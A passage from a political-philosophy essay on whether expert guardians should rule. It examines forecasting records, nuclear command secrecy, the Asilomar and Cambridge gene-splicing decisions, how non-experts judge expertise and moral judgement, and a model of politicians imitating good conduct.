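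Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies, often years ahead. They got little of the quick, clear feedback that surgeons and weather forecasters learn from, so his results don't show that expertise is useless in general. A virologist who predicts how a mutation will affect a cell can find out within weeks whether the prediction was right, but has had far less practice at predicting how often laboratories will have accidents or whether a hostile government will copy the work. Those forecasts are about people and institutions, so a long list of virology publications is weak evidence that someone makes them well.

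Experts on artificial intelligence have sometimes been badly wrong about their own field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, which is some evidence that knowing the field helped. But both groups erred in the same direction, so polling more of either wouldn't have corrected the mistake, and one result is far too little to rank the two groups as forecasters in general.

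The evidence therefore supports giving specialists more weight on questions inside their field, particularly where they have made many similar judgements and found out whether they were right. Catastrophes are rare, so people who would guard a powerful technology get little of this feedback about them. If a laboratory estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak and no outbreak follows, that result would be almost as likely if the true chance were one in a hundred. Even an honest expert with a perfect record may never have had their most important estimate properly tested.

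### Risks that somebody has to accept

Suppose the virologists are right that the experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an outbreak and a good chance of bringing a vaccine forward by two years. Two of them could agree on these odds and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one cares more about avoiding an outbreak. They could also disagree about who should bear the risk, since the people living near the laboratory might face most of the danger while the vaccine mainly helped people in another country.

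Skill is evidence of future success only on similar questions, and the virologists built their record on questions about what viruses do. No experiment can tell them how many extra deaths abroad justify a risk to the neighbours, so their record doesn't show that they answer such questions well. The neighbours know things about their own lives that are relevant to how bad an accident would be. In the 1970s, Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board of lay residents to consider a similar dispute over gene splicing.

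Landemore finds an early version of this distinction in Protagoras, a Greek thinker who appears in one of Plato's dialogues. He observed that when the Athenian assembly discussed shipbuilding, it listened only to people who knew the craft and shouted down everyone else, but it let anyone speak about the city's general direction. Landemore takes this to mean that nobody can identify the experts in advance on some questions. Whether to build a ship at all was presumably one of these, although the answer would have depended heavily on the shipwrights' estimate of the cost.

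A defender of guardianship can reply that questions of value also have better and worse answers (the "truth tenet"), so some people may be better at finding them, just as some are better at chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for a jury theorem to apply, it would be enough for a society to have constructed its own standard, as long as the standard existed before the vote.

I think the reply is right that some moral answers are better than others, but this helps the guardians less than it seems to. If moral questions have correct answers, Condorcet's theorem applies to them as well, and a large public whose members are each right slightly more often than wrong could outperform a few wise people. If the public shares a prejudice, it could do much worse. To tell which is the case, we need evidence about who judges moral questions well, and a record of technical success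 doesn't provide it. A virologist may also be unusually wise about risk and fairness, but she has to show this separately.

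## Nuclear weapons and gene splicing: two earlier cases of control by the few

Since 1945 a handful of officials in each nuclear-armed country have made most of the decisions about nuclear weapons, usually in secret. In 1974 a few biologists asked their whole field to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. Both groups knew far more than the public and could claim to mean well. The officials still have their power, but within about two years the biologists had to share theirs with a government agency and a city council.

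### Dahl on nuclear weapons

Dahl took up the problem in 1953, amid reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. Michael Krepon quotes his essay, "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process", in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more people than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader ever had. He didn't think ending the secrecy would be enough, because the choices also seemed too hard for most people to understand. He allowed that a healthy democracy might just need time to adjust.

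He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from the book, he grants that nuclear weapons policy is probably the strongest case for guardianship, since few policies are as complex and none could harm so many people. He then asks whether anyone has the moral knowledge, practical knowledge and virtue that a guardian would need.

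Nuclear strategy raises many moral questions, and Dahl takes several from a letter that the American Catholic bishops published in 1983. One is whether it is permissible to threaten a war that it would be monstrous to start. Another is what the point would be of destroying Soviet cities if Soviet missiles had already destroyed American ones. The bishops condemned that kind of retaliation. Even the choice of targets is partly a moral question. In a war game that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, the players aimed only at military targets, but the simulated death toll was 10 to 15 million. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners were especially good at answering such questions, and suspected that their work might dull their moral sense.

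An advocate of guardianship can reply that the planners were never true guardians, and that a society should train people who understand ethics as well as missiles. Dahl answers that no single discipline teaches both. As a test, he suggests that anyone who claims to have mastered such a discipline should set out policies in a dozen fields and let experts in each field examine them.

The planners' practical knowledge also had gaps. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. Dahl also cites the official who looked after the president's case of launch codes from the Johnson administration to Carter's. The official said no president could open the case because only some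 junior officers, aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination.

Better experts might have avoided those mistakes, but Dahl thinks no expertise can settle how much risk to accept. He imagines two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost every American. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chances of war were, say, 10 and 40 per cent, expected deaths would be about a tenth of the population either way (0.1 × 100 per cent and 0.4 × 25 per cent). The choice would then depend on how much worse it is to lose a whole nation than a quarter of one, and strategists have no special knowledge of that.

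In discussing virtue, Dahl distinguishes delegating authority from alienating it, which means giving it away permanently. The public can take back delegated authority if officials abuse it, whereas people ruled by guardians could recover theirs only by revolution. Formally, the American public has only delegated authority to nuclear officials. But Dahl doubts that this formality means much, in a passage from his book quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*. If most citizens don't know enough to judge on what terms they could safely delegate authority, he writes, they have lost control in practice, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

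Dahl also argues that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer democracy for most purposes, but a weak one for decisions about nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war might leave nobody to learn from it.

*Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) describes the book's alternative. Citizens would use interactive television to look up political issues at whatever level of difficulty suited them. Professional associations, not the government, would appoint commissions of scholars to check the information. About a thousand randomly chosen citizens would spend a year studying a single issue, with scholars advising them, and then rank the options. This "minipopulus" couldn't make law, but officials who disagreed with it would have to explain why. Dahl worried that the scholars might become guardians under another name. Another problem is that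 the citizens would need information that governments withhold. They could debate whether threatening retaliation is ever right, but they couldn't judge secret war plans.

### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), the president can ask military advisers for their opinion but doesn't need their agreement or that of Congress, and the advisers must then pass on the order and carry it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the rule to a National Security Council document of 1948. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that the rule is meant partly to stop a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a war. It does nothing to stop a president from starting one unwisely,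 which today's reformers want to prevent.

This only partly fits the definition of guardianship. Voters elect the president, and seldom for knowledge of nuclear strategy, so the person with the final say is usually an amateur. The experts below the president look more like guardians. Sterre van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po, writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that in every nuclear-armed state a small group of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts makes day-to-day policy. Congress has some control over the American arsenal through funding. Born (2007), in *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that Congress refused three years running to fund a new warhead. But he also reports that Eisenhower and Kennedy authorized commanders in advance to launch under specified conditions, and the documents showing this stayed secret for decades.

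Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well any of these people have done. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, Harvard professor Elaine Scarry discusses nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. She says the public knew about only one at the time and learned of the others thirty or forty years later, far too late to vote anyone out. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (van Buuren, 2025) reports that American nuclear documents stay classified for 57 years on average, and that officials have denied accidents and greatly understated costs.

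### What comes from the weapons and what from strategy

In her article, Van Buuren asks how much of this is unavoidable because of the weapons themselves, assuming for the sake of argument that deterrence works. She counts a policy as democratic if citizens can control it through elected representatives, through organisations such as parties and unions, or by taking part directly.

People usually argue that a single person should decide because enemy missiles could land minutes after they are detected and kill the government before it can respond. Van Buuren points out that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that after a Soviet attack on Europe it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult some legislators. Even retaliation can wait if submarines survive the attack, and India has chosen to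 delay its retaliation. Governments want a fast reply partly so that an elected leader can authorise it before dying, and this wish for democratic authorisation ends up excluding everyone else from the decision.

Deterrence also makes elections less informative. A leader who admits she would never launch weakens the threat, so a candidate who is bluffing has to sound exactly like one who means it. Voters who want to keep the threat but never carry it out can't tell which candidate agrees with them. People usually worry that bad candidates for power will imitate good ones, but deterrence requires candidates who would never launch to imitate those who would.

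Van Buuren attributes both problems, and much of the secrecy, to governments' choice of strategy. A government could instead rely on existential deterrence, the idea that an arsenal deters enemies simply by existing, and then consult more people and publish much more about costs, accidents and past decisions. But nobody can be sure what it takes to deter an enemy, and guessing wrong could be fatal, so governments have a strong incentive to choose the more demanding strategy and accept the loss of democracy that comes with it.

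Other conflicts with democracy would remain under any strategy. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to go on, but a few people can fight a nuclear war before anyone else has time to object. A war between nuclear powers would probably also destroy the courts and parliaments that could have held those people to account. It would affect everyone on earth, but Van Buuren calculates that even if every American and Russian could vote on it, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say. She concludes that countries can make their control of nuclear weapons much more democratic, but never fully democratic.

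The argument about people abroad applies to far more than nuclear weapons, since an engineered virus would also cross borders. None of these permanent conflicts is an argument for guardians, because a committee of experts couldn't call back a missile either and would be no easier to hold to account afterwards.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Defenders of control by experts and executives can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 0.95⁸¹, or less than 2 per cent, so the annual risk was probably below 5 per cent. But the chance would have been 44 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent a year and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record does little to show which of those two risks people have been living with. A risk of 1 per cent a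 year would more likely than not lead to a nuclear war within a century.

It is also hard to tell who deserves the credit. Van Buuren cites a 2010 study by Hans Born and colleagues, who found that the executive controls launch decisions in every nuclear-armed state they could get information about. We therefore can't compare these states with one where control was broader. Public and congressional opinion may also have restrained American presidents. Van Buuren adds that false alarms have nearly started a nuclear war many times, and that disobedience, technical failures and the weather have prevented accidents. If officials conceal near misses, outsiders can't tell whether a system was safe or just lucky.

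The starting date also matters, because the only uses of nuclear weapons in war happened under control by the few. A president and a small circle of advisers decided in secret to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists generally complied. Several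 signatories worked in the field, so the pause also restricted their own research.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most gene-splicing research could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, issued similar rules for the work it funded.

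The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. This helped the participants agree within four days and kept them close to questions that biologists were qualified to answer. Biologists were not qualified, however, to decide how much risk a laboratory's neighbours should bear. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they were making public policy in private. "In private" was a little unfair, since reporters attended the meeting, but the neighbours had no say in the result.

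### The Cambridge review board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say when Harvard University planned a laboratory there for moderately risky recombinant DNA work. Some Harvard scientists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, publicly opposed the laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council asked for a three-month pause, which it later extended. The city manager then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, none of whose members worked on recombinant DNA. The chair was Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who sold heating oil, and the other members included a nun trained as a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor, a community activist and a professor of environmental policy.

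The members spent about four months on the question. They heard from scientists on both sides and arranged a debate, run somewhat like a trial, where the scientists could challenge each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal rules, with some extra precautions and a city committee to oversee it. They also wrote that the prospect of new knowledge couldn't justify exposing the public to risks unless informed citizens were willing to accept them. The next month the council turned the recommendations into a law that also covered private companies, which the federal rules did not.

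This is evidence against the fear that lay people will panic or fail to follow the science. But it comes from only one board, in a city with two famous universities. The members ended up close to the federal rules, so it is hard to tell how much they judged for themselves and how much they deferred to the scientists who had written those rules. They also had help from experts who disagreed openly. If every biologist had sided with Harvard, the members would have had much less to test its claims against. Their task was limited to public health, so they set aside the larger moral questions, as the biologists at Asilomar had done.

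### How the cases compare

| | US nuclear command | Asilomar scientists | Cambridge board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any use of American nuclear weapons | Safety of one kind of experiment | Health risks of that research in one city |
| Duration | Permanent, though each president's term is limited | About two years, until federal rules | About four months |
| Who could overrule it | Voters at the next election, but nobody after a launch | Governments and funders; scientists could also ignore it | The city council |
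| What outsiders could see | Very little for decades | Published proposals and press reports | Public hearings and a published report |

The biologists had little power over anyone. Their moratorium worked because other scientists agreed to it. Unlike a mistaken nuclear launch, the precautions could be corrected later if they proved too strict or too lax. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

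Cambridge also had time to wait. The delay held up Harvard's laboratory for some months, while a president who believes that missiles are on their way has minutes to decide. But governments take years to decide how many warheads to build and what would justify using them first, so the need for speed can't explain why so few people take part in those decisions. Anyone defending that arrangement has to argue that it is needed for secrecy instead. The same would be true of the forty virologists, who could probably wait four months for a review board but might have to explain their dangerous method to its members.

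## How a non-expert can tell who is competent

None of the Cambridge board's members worked on recombinant DNA, but they had to decide which biologists to believe. Anyone who appoints or obeys an expert in an unfamiliar field has the same problem. Dishonest candidates make it worse, but it arises even when everyone is sincere, because people can misjudge how much they know.

### The problem in Plato's *Charmides*

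The classic version of the problem is in Plato's *Charmides* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1927). At the start of the dialogue, Critias wants an excuse to call over his young cousin Charmides, who has been having headaches. He sends a servant to tell Charmides that a doctor is there to see him, and asks Socrates to pretend to know a cure.

Critias later suggests that temperance, a Greek virtue close to good sense, is knowing what one knows and what one doesn't. Socrates sees what this would be worth in politics. Rulers who could also recognise knowledge in other people would give every task to somebody who understood it, and the state would run without error. They wouldn't need to be doctors or builders themselves. But Socrates doubts that anyone could recognise knowledge in this general way. His argument is roughly this:

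1. To test whether someone is a real doctor, you have to examine what he says and does about health and disease.
2. Only a person who knows medicine can tell whether those words are true and those actions right.
3. Only doctors know medicine.
4. Therefore only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack.

Socrates thinks that in every other craft, too, only an expert can tell who is competent. If he is right, rulers who lack expertise can't make up for it by appointing experts, because they would need that expertise to choose well. An elected government that hired a virologist to license dangerous experiments would be guessing whether the virologist was competent.

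The second premise is the weak one. Charmides doesn't need to know any medicine to notice that his headache has gone. One recovery proves little, since most headaches pass anyway, but a hundred patients recovering faster than people who saw no doctor would be good evidence that their doctor was competent. The argument holds only where outsiders can't see whether the expert was right.

### Arguments, agreement, credentials and interests

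Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two supposed experts disagree. The novice can't settle the question directly, but may still be able to tell which expert is more likely to be right. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence about the two: the arguments they exchange, their track records, their interests and biases, appraisals of their ability, and agreement from other experts.

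Listening to experts argue can help even a novice who can't judge their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. The Cambridge board arranged its debate between scientists partly to get this kind of evidence. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, as Goldman admits, because coaching produces them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

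Agreement among experts gives a novice no extra evidence if they all defer to the same person. Five experts who always defer to a senior colleague are no more reliable than she is. Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

He proves this with Bayes' rule, which measures the strength of evidence by how much likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an expert accepts 80 per cent of the true claims she considers and 20 per cent of the false ones. Her acceptance is four times likelier if the claim is true, so a novice who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should now think it 80 per cent likely. If a second, equally good expert judges the claim independently and also accepts it, the odds are multiplied by four again, and the novice should move to 94 per cent. If the second expert simply copies the first, the novice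 should stay at 80 per cent, and a thousand copiers wouldn't change that. The second expert's agreement also adds nothing if he adopts the first one's opinion only 40 per cent of the time, but does so as often when it is false as when it is true.

Experts can talk to each other and still provide separate evidence. An expert who agrees with a colleague only after checking their reasoning for flaws had a real chance of catching a mistake. Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to do this checking, because scientists tend to criticise each other. Levy doubts that outsiders can tell whether they have done it. Scientists constantly have to rely on each other's work, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to know how much reliance is too much. People who reject mainstream climate science often accept that most climate scientists disagree with them but attribute the consensus to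 groupthink, and a novice can't refute that by pointing to the number of scientists who agree.

Credentials are also a form of agreement. Goldman assumes that examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and believe the claims that the examiners consider fundamental. A degree in astrology could meet that standard. Credentials are better evidence of competence if outsiders have another reason to trust the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of aeronautical engineering. He can barely understand what an individual engineer says, but planes rarely crash, so he trusts the profession and therefore its licences.

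A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about anything else. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, which could explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to justify reading their studies more sceptically. This kind of evidence is less useful if both experts, or a whole field, have something to gain. Researchers competing for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, leaving no unbiased colleague to compare them with. Nearly everyone qualified to assess the forty virologists' experiment might be a virologist who hopes that such work will continue.

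Levy accepts that people use tests like Goldman's and that the tests are sensible, but he objects that they only extend trust a person already has. Someone who trusts medical journals can rely on them to choose between two doctors, whereas someone who believes that drug companies control the journals will apply the same tests and choose the other doctor. Both will think they have checked carefully. So the tests help least when people have no idea whom to trust, or already trust the wrong side. The objection is weakest when people who trust different authorities can all see the same result.

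### Track records and events that happen once

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them because anyone can sometimes check later a claim that only experts can assess today. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Hardly anyone could judge the prediction now, but on that day people in Santa Fe will only have to look up. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must know something that other people don't, even if a novice has no idea what it is.

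When a problem has many possible answers, someone who gets it right is unlikely to have guessed. A doctor who finds the right drug among tens of thousands, or an engineer who finds a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon, has almost certainly not guessed. People who pass this test can then help a non-expert find others to trust, because they train others and can say who else in their field is good. Goldman doesn't claim this always works. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

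A track record is good evidence only if the expert has faced many similar questions and outsiders can see every answer and every result. Eclipse prediction meets this standard almost perfectly. Surgery comes fairly close, since a surgeon may perform the same operation hundreds of times and anyone can count how many patients survive. But a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients will look better than he is.

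An unprecedented technology doesn't meet the standard if the question is whether it will cause a catastrophe. One experiment without an outbreak barely distinguishes the virologists' estimate of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a hundred. It would take about 300 experiments without an outbreak to make the higher figure look implausible, because if that figure is right, running that many has about a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one outbreak, which is the disaster the test was meant to rule out.

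Outsiders can still check parts of the estimate. The virologists' figure presumably depends on how often safety cabinets leak, how long the virus survives on a bench and how often staff infect themselves with less dangerous germs. Laboratories record such things, so a review board could ask the virologists to predict them and later check the predictions against the records. A group should lose its claim to special trust if it predicts badly and earn some if it predicts well. Even a group that predicts well might have the overall estimate wrong, because two safeguards could fail together for a reason nobody had considered.

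### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Guardians also choose ends, so they need good moral judgement as well as technical skill. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that some people can be better at moral judgement than others. Someone who wants to do right still has to collect the facts, decide which matter, apply principles to them and watch for bias and bad reasoning. A person who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. Singer thought moral philosophers had them.

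Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common objections to this view, including the lack of a clear way to identify moral experts. He still denies that philosophers are moral experts, because their theories ultimately rest on a common-sense morality that everyone shares. Singer's argument is also less helpful to guardians than it seems, because a society can give ordinary people time and information, as Cambridge did for the board that spent four months on gene splicing.

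The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that it is hard to recognise who has good moral judgement. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* traces her argument to two assumptions. The first is that people should give the opinion of an equally able and informed person as much weight as their own. The second is that on moral matters they should regard everybody as such an equal, because they have no independent way to pick out the better judges. Nguyen quotes McGrath as saying that for moral vision "we possess no analogue to an eye exam". An optician can test someone's eyesight without first agreeing with them about what is on the horizon, but people usually decide that someone has good moral judgement because they agree with that person's conclusions.

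This argument gives both the public and the guardians themselves reason to doubt the guardians' judgment. If the virologists have no independent evidence that they weigh risks to strangers better than the neighbours do, they should be less sure of their own view when the neighbours disagree. Cholbi adds that who counts as a moral expert depends on one's moral theory. A person who thinks that only consequences matter will look for an expert who is good at predicting them, while a person who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences will look for one who refuses to do them.

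Most of us accept a mechanic's word about an engine but would think it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a wise friend said so. One explanation is that people ought to make moral judgements for themselves. Julia Driver (2006) questions this explanation in *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise* by comparing morality with art, where borrowed opinions raise the same worry even though people usually think taste is less objective than morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. If so, reluctance to defer on moral questions would be reasonable whenever people can't tell who the better judges are, but it wouldn't show that there are none.

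*Moral expertise* (Driver, 2013) defends a modest form of moral expertise. Driver compares it to skill in a language, where a fluent speaker automatically hears that a sentence is wrong, often without being able to state the rule. She thinks a person is an expert only in a particular area and only compared with particular other people. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of dying patients might be a moral expert on telling families bad news, compared with a newly qualified doctor, and have no special insight into taxation. Expertise this limited is easier to believe in but much less useful to guardians, who claim to judge well across every subject they govern. Guardians would also find it hard to justify an automatic judgement to people who didn't share it. Driver has also warned, as Nguyen notes, that seeming intelligent is a poor guide to moral expertise.

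### Cognitive islands

Nguyen explains why some fields are much harder than others for outsiders to judge. He calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts have no test for who is good at it and it has no links to another field where they do have one. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people can't tell a good particle physics paper from nonsense, but nuclear engineers rely on the field, and anyone can see that reactors produce electricity. Nguyen thinks morality and art appreciation are likely islands, and perhaps philosophy too. Other fields come close for a time. He suggests high finance did before the mortgage crash of the 2000s, when outsiders would have found it very hard to check what bankers were doing.

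On an island, people have to use their own judgement of the subject to choose whom to trust. Those whose judgement is roughly sound will tend to choose good advisers and improve, while those whose judgement is badly wrong will choose advisers who share their errors, take the agreement as confirmation and become more confident. Nguyen calls the second outcome a runaway echo chamber. It can happen even when everyone involved is honestly and diligently looking for the best advice.

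A ruling group that selects its own members is especially likely to end up in this position. Suppose the forty virologists are slightly too relaxed about risks to other people, and hire colleagues whose attitude to risk seems sensible to them. They will reject cautious applicants as timid and hire reckless ones. Each new colleague will then agree with the rest, which will look like further evidence that the group was right. Plato's guardians also train and choose their own successors, so an early mistake about justice could last as long as the city.

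Nguyen thinks that people who disagree deeply about morality can still find good moral advisers for themselves, but not advisers whom everybody accepts. Viehoff relied on much the same point when he denied that expertise could give rulers authority over a divided society.

### Partial ways to recognise good moral judgement

Cholbi once argued that moral advice is useless, because the only people who need it lack moral expertise and can't recognise it in others. Nguyen replies that almost nobody is a complete moral novice. A man who knows that he often offends people over race can ask a friend whose judgement he has found good on other moral questions. Her record is some reason to trust her about race, where his own judgement is unreliable. He can also check the factual part of her advice, such as whether his last joke hurt people. These partial checks are better at exposing bad judges than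 at identifying good ones, since a well-informed cynic would also get the facts right.

People can also learn to recognise someone better than themselves. Nguyen describes a teacher who keeps challenging a student's considered opinions with new arguments. The student thinks them over, usually finds them better than his own and changes his mind. This pattern gives him evidence that the teacher's judgment is better than his, which mere agreement wouldn't provide. It answers the worry that nobody could recognise a moral superior. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that the leader's arguments have repeatedly corrected his mistakes, and millions of citizens would need years to get to know a ruler this well.

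Consistency is easier to test in public. A review board could ask the virologists whether they would approve the same experiment if a rival laboratory wanted to do it beside their own children's school. If they accept the risk in one case and reject it in the other, and can't point to a relevant difference, at least one of those judgments is wrong. Neighbours with very different moral views could agree on that. But a person can be consistently wrong, and someone who cared nothing for human life, including his own, would pass this test easily.

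Moral judgements that later win wide acceptance are the closest moral equivalent of Goldman's eclipse. In the 1730s the Quaker Benjamin Lay denounced slave-owning in Pennsylvania, and his fellow Quakers disowned him. Almost everyone now thinks he was right. McGrath has conceded, in reply to the philosopher Nathan King, that people may not always have been moral equals in her sense. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, thinks the same is true of some current disputes, and that supporters of gender equality and same-sex marriage can already reject the claim that their opponents are equally good judges of those questions.

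An eclipse happens whatever anyone believes, whereas later generations judge Lay by moral views that people like him helped to spread. Their agreement with him is much better evidence if they changed their minds for good reasons, such as hearing people who had escaped slavery describe it, but deciding which reasons were good again takes moral judgement. It is also easy to remember the lone dissenters who won and forget the many who were wrong. The verdict on Lay took generations, so this kind of evidence is useless for choosing living rulers to decide a new question.

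These checks are more useful for choosing an adviser than a ruler. Someone who takes moral advice from a friend can start with small questions, see how the advice turns out and stop listening if it seems bad. Citizens could test guardians this way only if the guardians' early decisions were minor and the citizens could still remove them, but the virologists' first important decision might release the virus.

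## How an outsider can tell who is well motivated

Good motives are easier to fake than skill. A selfish person needs only self-control to act kindly for years, so someone who sees a candidate return a lost wallet or turn down a bribe learns what the candidate did, but not why. By contrast, a long run of correct eclipse predictions is strong evidence of skill, because nobody could make them without it.

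Outsiders can only test a would-be guardian before he has supreme power, so they have to judge him from situations where he had less power and more to lose. Bad motives are also easier to hide than incompetence, because a candidate can seem well motivated without his motives improving, while an incompetent surgeon has to learn surgery to seem competent for long.

Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions, raises this problem in *The Republic*. He imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and doubts that anyone would stay honest while wearing it. He adds that a perfectly unjust man would have a perfect reputation for justice. To be sure that a man is just, we would have to give him a reputation for injustice and see whether he stayed just while suffering for it. This is a good test, but it can't be used to choose rulers, because nobody would appoint a man with that reputation.

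### A model of imitation

Political scientists and economists have worked out the problem most precisely for elections. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, James Fearon (1999) calls an agent accountable to someone if the agent is supposed to act on that person's behalf and that person can punish or reward the agent. Voters can use this power to punish bad performance, or to select politicians who would behave well even without the threat of punishment. Guardians don't answer to the people they rule, so those people can't punish them and have to rely entirely on the right guardians having been selected.

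The economist Timothy Besley, in *Principled Agents?* (2006), built a model with both uses of the vote, which Tommaso Nannicini sets out in *Political Economics*, his lecture slides. In outline, it works like this:

1. Every politician is either good or bad. A share π of them are good. Voters know π but can't see which kind they have elected.
2. The politician makes a decision. A good one always does what is best for the voters. A bad one would gain by doing the opposite, and how much he would gain varies by chance.
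3. The voters see the result. They either keep the politician or replace him with another from the same pool.
4. Whoever is now in office makes a second decision, with no election to follow.

A bad politician misbehaves in the last step because he has no reason to behave well. In the second step, he compares what he could gain from misbehaving now with what he would gain from staying in office. If staying is worth more, he imitates a good politician. Let λ be the share of bad politicians who do this.

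The politicians who behave well at first are then the good ones, a share π of the total, and the imitators, a share (1 − π)λ. After good conduct, the probability that a politician is good is

π / (π + (1 − π)λ)

Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidates are good, so π is 0.2. If none of the 80 bad candidates imitates the good ones, only the 20 good ones behave well, and good conduct proves good character. If half of the bad candidates imitate them, 60 candidates behave well and 20 of those are good, so the probability that a well-behaved candidate is good is 33 per cent. If all of the bad candidates imitate them, all 100 behave well, and the probability is still 20 per cent, as it was before the voters saw how anyone behaved.

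In this model, good politicians never misbehave, so bad conduct still proves that a politician is bad. A trial is therefore better at ruling candidates out than at showing that the rest are good.

There is some evidence that real politicians imitate. Nannicini cites work by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, who used independent audits of Brazilian local governments. Mayors who could still stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources than mayors who couldn't. If voters tend to keep honest mayors, the ones in their final term should be more honest on average, so the result suggests that much of the earlier good conduct was due to the coming election. (Holding power may also have changed the mayors.)

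### Why a larger prize makes good conduct less informative

How many bad candidates imitate depends on what they expect to get by it. Suppose, for illustration, that misbehaving during the trial would bring a bad candidate anything from nothing to $10 million, with every amount equally likely, and that each year of power afterwards is worth $1 million to him. If the job lasts one year, he behaves well only when the temptation is below $1 million, which happens a tenth of the time. With 20 per cent of candidates good, the figures are:

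| Years of power on offer | Bad candidates who imitate (λ) | Chance of being good after good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 or more | 1 | 20% |

A bad candidate has more reason to behave well while waiting for power if that power will last longer or be harder to take back. If people can remove a ruler as soon as he abuses his position, the candidate can expect only a short period of abuse, which may not be worth the wait. Wider powers also strengthen the incentive. Plato's rulers have power over everything for life, so their good conduct beforehand is very weak evidence of good motives. The same conduct would be quite informative if the candidate wanted to run a single city service for a year.

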